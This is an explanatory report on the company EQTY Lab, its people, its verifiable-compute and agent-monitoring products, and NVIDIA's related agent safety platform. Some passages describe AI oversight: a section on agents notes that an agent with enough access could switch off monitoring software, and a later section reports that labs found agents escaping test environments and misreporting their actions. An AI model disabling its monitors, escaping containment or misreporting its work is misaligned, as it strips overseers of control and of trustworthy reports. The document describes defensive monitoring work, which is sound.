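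Less is known about who owns EQTY Lab. Swiss law does not require an unlisted company of this kind to publish its accounts or list of shareholders, and there is no known announcement of an early investment round. In 2025 EQTY Lab was a finalist in the Innovation Sandbox, a contest for young security companies at the RSAC conference in San Francisco. The organisers offered each finalist that year a $5 million investment. NSFOCUS profiled EQTY Lab for the contest but did not mention the money, and there is no known confirmation that EQTY Lab accepted it or on what terms. If it did, this would be the largest investment in the company for which the amount is public.

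### The founder, the staff and the university lab

Dotan is the only founder on record, though other people may have held shares or worked on the idea from the beginning. Axios called him the company's "founder" in January 2024, and an EQTY Lab release from December 2024 gives his title as "Founder".

The ClimateGPT paper has seven authors from EQTY Lab: Dotan, Michael Ramos, Andrew Stanco, Jon Gabriel, Ariana Fowler, Jordan Taylor and Dean Moro. Fowler was head of research and spoke for the company at the launch. *Ariana Spring*, a CoinDesk biography for the Consensus conference later in 2024, gives Spring the same post. Fowler and Spring are very probably the same person, though neither source confirms it. Spring had earlier worked on humanitarian uses of blockchain at UNICEF and at the software company ConsenSys.

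Thulke and colleagues separately thank eight members of EQTY Lab's "engineering and cryptography team". Two of them connect the company directly to the Starling Lab. Benedict Lau was already Starling's chief technology officer in 2022, according to his speaker profile for DWeb Camp, a gathering of people who build decentralised networks. The other, Yurko Jaremko, is almost certainly the engineer listed on the lab's website only as Yurko. According to the lab's page *Yurko*, he joined in 2021 and worked on early versions of the software that captures, stores and verifies files. The lab still lists Lau as chief technology officer and Yurko as head of engineering, so neither man left Starling for EQTY Lab.

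Lau and Jaremko may not have been EQTY Lab employees either. Both are co-founding members of Hypha, a technology co-operative that lists Starling and EQTY Lab among its clients. Hypha describes its work for EQTY Lab as developing verifiable computing systems for AI governance. Lau and Jaremko could therefore have worked for both Starling and EQTY Lab through Hypha. An account called "YurkoWasHere" was still active in EQTY Lab's Hugging Face organisation in 2026, which suggests that the arrangement has lasted, though the username is the only evidence.

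Morrison joined later, in 2025, after 17 years in the federal government, where she worked on the regulation of health technology. She is a mechanical engineer and applied mathematician. She recalls companies sending regulators their test results as PDFs, some containing only screenshots, so officials had little means of checking the work. She first heard of verifiable computing a few months before her talk, when EQTY Lab launched its product, so she had no part in the founding.

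Among the Starling Lab's professors, Dan Boneh has the clearest link to the company. The ClimateGPT paper gives him "special thanks" directly after EQTY Lab's engineers, without explaining what he did. The December 2024 release mentions advisers at Stanford and MIT but does not name them.

Protocol Labs and Filecoin also supplied technology to both Starling Lab and EQTY Lab, though no shared funder is on record. Starling Lab lists Stanford, USC, Protocol Labs and the Filecoin charity as funders, along with a donor-advised fund from Ampathy and the IOG Research Hub. None of these is listed as a sponsor of ClimateGPT, and Hedera, which did sponsor it, is not on Starling's list.

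There is no known licence from Stanford or USC to EQTY Lab, and no sign that either university owns shares in it. The company may not have needed a separate licence to build on Starling's work, because the lab releases its tools as open source and anyone, including a business run by the lab's founding director, may reuse the code under its public licence.

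## What EQTY Lab means by AI integrity, and how it carried the method over, 2024 to 2026

### A mission in changing words

EQTY Lab calls its main product the AI Integrity Suite, but its releases on Verifiable Compute and Verifiable Runtime do not define "AI integrity". In practice, the term refers to the software's ability to record which data, code and rules went into an AI system, in a form that outsiders can check, and to stop a system that breaks one of those rules.

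The company's stated ambition in January 2024 went further. Dotan's speaker biography for Davos described a start-up using cryptography to "reinvent the corporate form for responsible AI". In its ClimateGPT release the same week, EQTY Lab (2024) offered developers an "AI integrity fabric" to authenticate, secure and govern models. The version Hedera published adds that the suite enables "equitable governance" of data and algorithms. "Reinvent the corporate form" and "equitable governance" probably refer to the "collective governance" in the company's trademark filings, and perhaps also to sharing an AI system's income with its contributors.

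The Attribution Ledger is the part of the suite closest to this idea. NSFOCUS describes it as a blockchain record of who contributed data or work to a model, which the owner can use to divide up payments. NSFOCUS gives the example of Living Content, a creative platform whose artists could see how AI developers used their work and be paid for it. The other modules are closer to what a compliance department needs. With Governance Studio, staff can turn a regulation into rules for software to apply, and they don't have to write code to do it. The suite also includes the Lineage Explorer from the ClimateGPT release.

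By December 2024 the company had dropped "equitable" from its standard description. It now said its suite made the governance of data, models and agents "accountable to all stakeholders". (An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a company database.) Accountability is a weaker promise than equity, because an accountable owner has to show what it did but need not give contributors a say. In July 2025 EQTY Lab (2025) dropped data and models from the description, leaving only agents, and replaced media with finance among the industries it named. It used the same wording in March 2026. In all these versions, the company describes using cryptography to let people other than the operator check how an AI system is governed.

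Integrity in this sense differs from safety and truth, because a model with a complete and accurate record can still give false or dangerous answers. The company's language sometimes blurs this distinction. EQTY Lab mostly uses "alignment" to mean an agent's compliance with its operator's policies, while researchers generally use the word for the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

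### From the camera to the processor

Nothing in the record for ClimateGPT prevented a developer from listing a dataset that the training run never used. The Starling Lab had faced a similar problem with photographs and dealt with it by moving the signing into the camera. Verifiable Compute takes a similar approach to AI by having the computer that runs the training also produce the record.

In a March 2026 release, EQTY Lab (2026) lists Yurko Jaremko, an engineer who wrote early versions of Starling's software, as "Co-Founder, Head of Verifiable Compute". The company's 2024 releases named only Dotan as founder, so Jaremko is a second founder on record and evidently more than an outside contractor. The 2026 release does not give the date he took the title.

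Ordinarily, whoever controls a server's operating system can read or change any program running on it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that seals off the code and data inside it from the rest of the computer. In Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions, the sealed area holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so the cloud company's staff cannot read it. Most AI training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), so Verifiable Compute extends the sealed area to NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs.

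Someone who rents such a machine needs evidence that it is really sealed, and the processor provides this through attestation. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The GPU signs a similar report about its own firmware and settings. A checker who knows the expected hashes can then confirm that the right software started on a genuine chip.

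This does not cover the training data, which arrive later. EQTY Lab therefore adds what it calls a notary, which records every piece of data and code that the sealed machine uses. Morrison said that ordinary attestations prove confidentiality and the environment, and that EQTY Lab adds proof of "governance, correctness, and computation". "Correctness" here can only mean that the stated code ran on the stated inputs, not that the code is free of bugs.

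The software then strings these records together. According to Hedera (2024), which supplies the ledger, it compiles the attestations for a whole series of steps into a manifest and anchors that manifest on Hedera with a timestamp. Each part has a counterpart in Starling's work:

| Starling Lab | EQTY Lab |
|---|---|
| Photograph or video | Dataset, program code or model weights (the model's parameters) |
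| Signature from a camera or phone | Attestation from a processor and GPU |
| Log of crops and caption changes | Record of training steps and tests |
| Archive record, with its hash on several ledgers | Manifest, anchored on Hedera |
| Copies on several independent storage networks | Data usually stay with their owner |

The last two rows show where the company departed from the lab's method. The Starling Lab avoided relying on a single registry, but Hedera, a partner and former sponsor, is the only ledger named in EQTY Lab's announcements of Verifiable Compute. Storage has changed too. NSFOCUS notes that companies can keep the full data in private systems and publish only its hashes. That suits a hospital or a bank, which could not put patient or customer files on a public network. But if the owner later deletes a dataset, no one can check it against the published hash.

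### A bank checks its training data

Suppose a bank wants a model that recommends whether to grant a loan, and its rules allow training only on data its risk office has approved. The office reviews a file of 400,000 past applications, removes the applicants' postcodes, and signs the hash of the finished file. That hash goes on a list of approved datasets.

The engineers then start a sealed virtual machine. The processor and GPU produce their attestations, which show that the machine is running the bank's training program together with EQTY Lab's software. As the dataset loads, the software hashes it and checks the hash against the approved list. If an engineer has restored the postcodes, hoping for better predictions, the hash will not match.

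If the system fails a mandatory check, what EQTY Lab calls a "governance gate" halts it and can open a case in the bank's own software, through connectors to ServiceNow, Databricks and Palantir. If the system passes, training goes ahead. When training ends, the software hashes the new model's weights and records that this program, running on this file, produced them. The bank receives a certificate that anyone with access can verify in a web browser, and the manifest goes onto the ledger.

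Two years later, a regulator asks what data the model was trained on. An auditor hashes the weights now in use and finds the same hash in the manifest. The auditor then traces the signatures back to Intel and NVIDIA, looks up the date on Hedera, and compares the dataset's hash with the list that the risk office signed. The auditor doesn't need to read any loan applications, but does need access to the weights. Without them, the auditor can't tell which model made a recommendation unless the bank also runs its daily decisions inside the sealed environment.

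Morrison demonstrated something similar in early 2025 with MindEye2, a research model that uses brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at. The Lineage Explorer showed which data had gone into the model and that the computing ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. According to Morrison, EQTY Lab verified the model's test results without rerunning the whole process or showing the underlying data to an outside auditor.

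### What the certificate leaves open

The bank's certificate links a program, a file and a model, but it does not establish that the bank had the right to use its customers' data or that the past decisions in the file were fair. If loan officers used to turn down people from poorer districts, the model may learn to do the same from other details, such as the applicant's employer, even though the postcodes were removed. The certificate would still be valid because the risk office approved the file.

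NSFOCUS is too optimistic in suggesting that a company can make every AI operation comply automatically with the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act by writing them into a policy. Software can check whether a dataset is on a list or whether somebody has filed a document. But the Act also requires judgements, such as whether the training data for a high-risk system are sufficiently representative, and software can record such a judgement but can't check whether it was sound.

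The record also doesn't cover what happened before it began, as with the Shoah Foundation's old interviews. Many companies build on a model that somebody else trained. The larger ClimateGPT models began as Meta's Llama 2, and Meta has not published a list of the data it used. A certificate for the later training can identify the exact Llama 2 file, but not the data Meta used to train it.

All of this also depends on the chips. Researchers have shown that an attacker with physical access to a server can undermine trusted execution environments, and chipmakers have replied that such attacks fall outside the threats the technology addresses. A chip's attestation does not show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's bench. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that a cloud provider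 can vouch for the location, but customers must then trust the provider's own verification service.

Hedera argues that if someone later discovers a weakness, the ledger's timestamps let people keep trusting attestations made before the discovery. This protects against forgers who learn of the flaw afterward, because they cannot backdate a ledger entry, but not against anyone who was already using the flaw before it became public.

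### Claims without outside tests

There is no known independent audit, security test or performance measurement of Verifiable Compute. Morrison said verification costs 10% as much as the computing itself. In a July 2025 release, EQTY Lab claimed a speed-up of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods", without naming the methods or the task. The comparison may be with zero-knowledge proofs, which are very slow for large models. If so, the two methods offer different guarantees, since a zero-knowledge proof, unlike Verifiable Compute, does not require trust in a chipmaker.

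Morrison and Hedera both say the system reaches level 3 of SLSA, a set of industry standards for showing how software was built, but neither names an assessor. NSFOCUS credits EQTY Lab with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, but EQTY Lab's own releases on Verifiable Compute do not mention it.

The role of the chipmakers is also unclear. The December 2024 announcement on EQTY Lab's website says that the company built the system on Intel's and NVIDIA's technology. The version in AIwire's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Introduce Verifiable Compute AI Framework* (2024) says that EQTY Lab acted "in collaboration with" both, and NSFOCUS calls the system "jointly developed". Both chipmakers, which sell the chips that the product requires, supplied a quotation and a press contact, so they clearly approved of the launch. Intel's Anand Pashupathy said that EQTY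 Lab provided "another level of trust". NVIDIA's Michael O'Connor praised secure processors in general and did not mention EQTY Lab.

The partners also disagree on when customers could use the system. EQTY Lab announced that it had delivered the system to its first clients in December 2024, without naming them. On the same day, Hedera said the system would launch in the first quarter of 2025. A later Hedera case study repeats the closing sentence of Hedera's earlier statement almost word for word but changes the date to 2026, which looks more like an edit to old text than a second launch.

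### From models to agents

In July 2025 EQTY Lab announced that Verifiable Compute ran on Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of GPUs, which can also protect data as they travel between the GPU and the rest of the machine. The British cloud company SCAN provided the hardware. EQTY Lab said that Accenture's public-sector AI laboratory in Brussels would test and deploy the system for government and defence customers, but there is no known report of the outcome. The company had also joined the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation group that promotes trusted execution environments. According to the consortium's welcome note, EQTY Lab uses AMD's version of the technology as well as Intel's.

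EQTY Lab launched a product for governments in October 2025, in partnership with the Hedera Foundation. It runs on NVIDIA's cloud and registers the actions of AI agents and their human supervisors on Hedera's ledger. crypto.news' *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera*, which follows the partners' press release, lists public safety and critical infrastructure among the intended uses but does not name any government that had bought the product.

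Agents are harder to govern this way than training runs. The bank's model used one file and one program, and the software could check both before training started. An agent chooses which files to open and which systems to contact as it runs, so a check at the start shows little about what it will do later. If the monitoring software runs on the same machine, an agent with enough access might also switch that software off.

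Dotan presented Verifiable Runtime at NVIDIA's GTC conference in San Jose in March 2026. It runs the agent on the server's main processor and moves the monitoring to a BlueField data processing unit, a separate processor in the same server. The unit can read the agent's memory, but the agent cannot access the unit. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus software monitors for threats, and the unit signs its observations with its own keys. EQTY Lab describes the overhead on the main system as "near-zero", again without publishing measurements.

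The system also records what the company calls delegation chains. If an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier and that agent passes part of the job to another agent, the chain shows who authorised each step. An investigator could trace a wrong payment back to the original instruction, much as an editor could trace a cropped photograph back to the camera.

This brings the product closer to safety than earlier versions, because it can block a forbidden action as well as record it. Some of its checks are fixed rules, such as a ban on contacting a particular server, which give the same answer every time. Others use guardrail models, AI models that judge whether behaviour is acceptable. An attestation can show that the guardrail model ran but not that it judged correctly. The separate processor protects the record mainly from the agent. The company operating the agent still writes the rules,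 and if they are lax, the record will show no violations.

It is unclear how much of this customers could use in March. EQTY Lab announced a launch, but in the same release it described a "roadmap" with the conference demonstration as the first step. The demonstration used OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in isolation. Ofir Arkin, a senior security architect at NVIDIA, endorsed Verifiable Runtime.

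### Hala Systems and NVIDIA's own platform

Of EQTY Lab's reported projects, the one closest to the Starling Lab's work is with Hala Systems, the Starling Lab's partner on the Kharkiv dossier. The Starling Lab and Hala had a well-established relationship before EQTY Lab had any public profile. A Starling Lab timeline shows them still working together in March 2023, when they briefed Beth Van Schaack, by then a US ambassador, on their work for Ukraine. According to NSFOCUS, EQTY Lab and Hala have since supported European prosecutors in cases related to Ukraine, using "verifiable AI agents" to protect digital evidence and keep the analysis of it open to inspection.

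If that is accurate, the method is again being used on evidence, and the record now also covers the software that analyses it. A defence lawyer could ask which model sorted the videos and what instructions it had. But NSFOCUS names no prosecutor's office or case, and it made several mistakes about ClimateGPT. No prosecutor is known to have confirmed the claim.

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA released an Open Agent Safety Platform with a design much like Verifiable Runtime's. It combines OpenShell with NVIDIA Sentry, a monitor that runs on BlueField-4 units, out of the agent's reach (NVIDIA, 2026). The company was responding to reports from leading AI laboratories that agents had escaped from test environments and in some cases misreported what they had done. Arkin, who had endorsed EQTY Lab's product in March, wrote NVIDIA's announcement with three others.

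Abinaya (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* that more than 100 organisations back the platform. There is no known confirmation that EQTY Lab is one of them. The overlap in hardware and the link through Arkin make its membership plausible, but both would exist whether or not the company had joined.

The platform could help EQTY Lab by leading more companies to buy the hardware that Verifiable Runtime needs, but it could also hurt EQTY Lab's sales. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, describes it as free and open source, and Sentry already monitors agents, enforces policies and keeps activity records. A customer who only wants to control its own agents may have little reason to pay for a second system. EQTY Lab probably has a stronger case with customers who must prove to a regulator or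 a court what their agents did, for whom the signed record and the ledger matter more than the monitoring.
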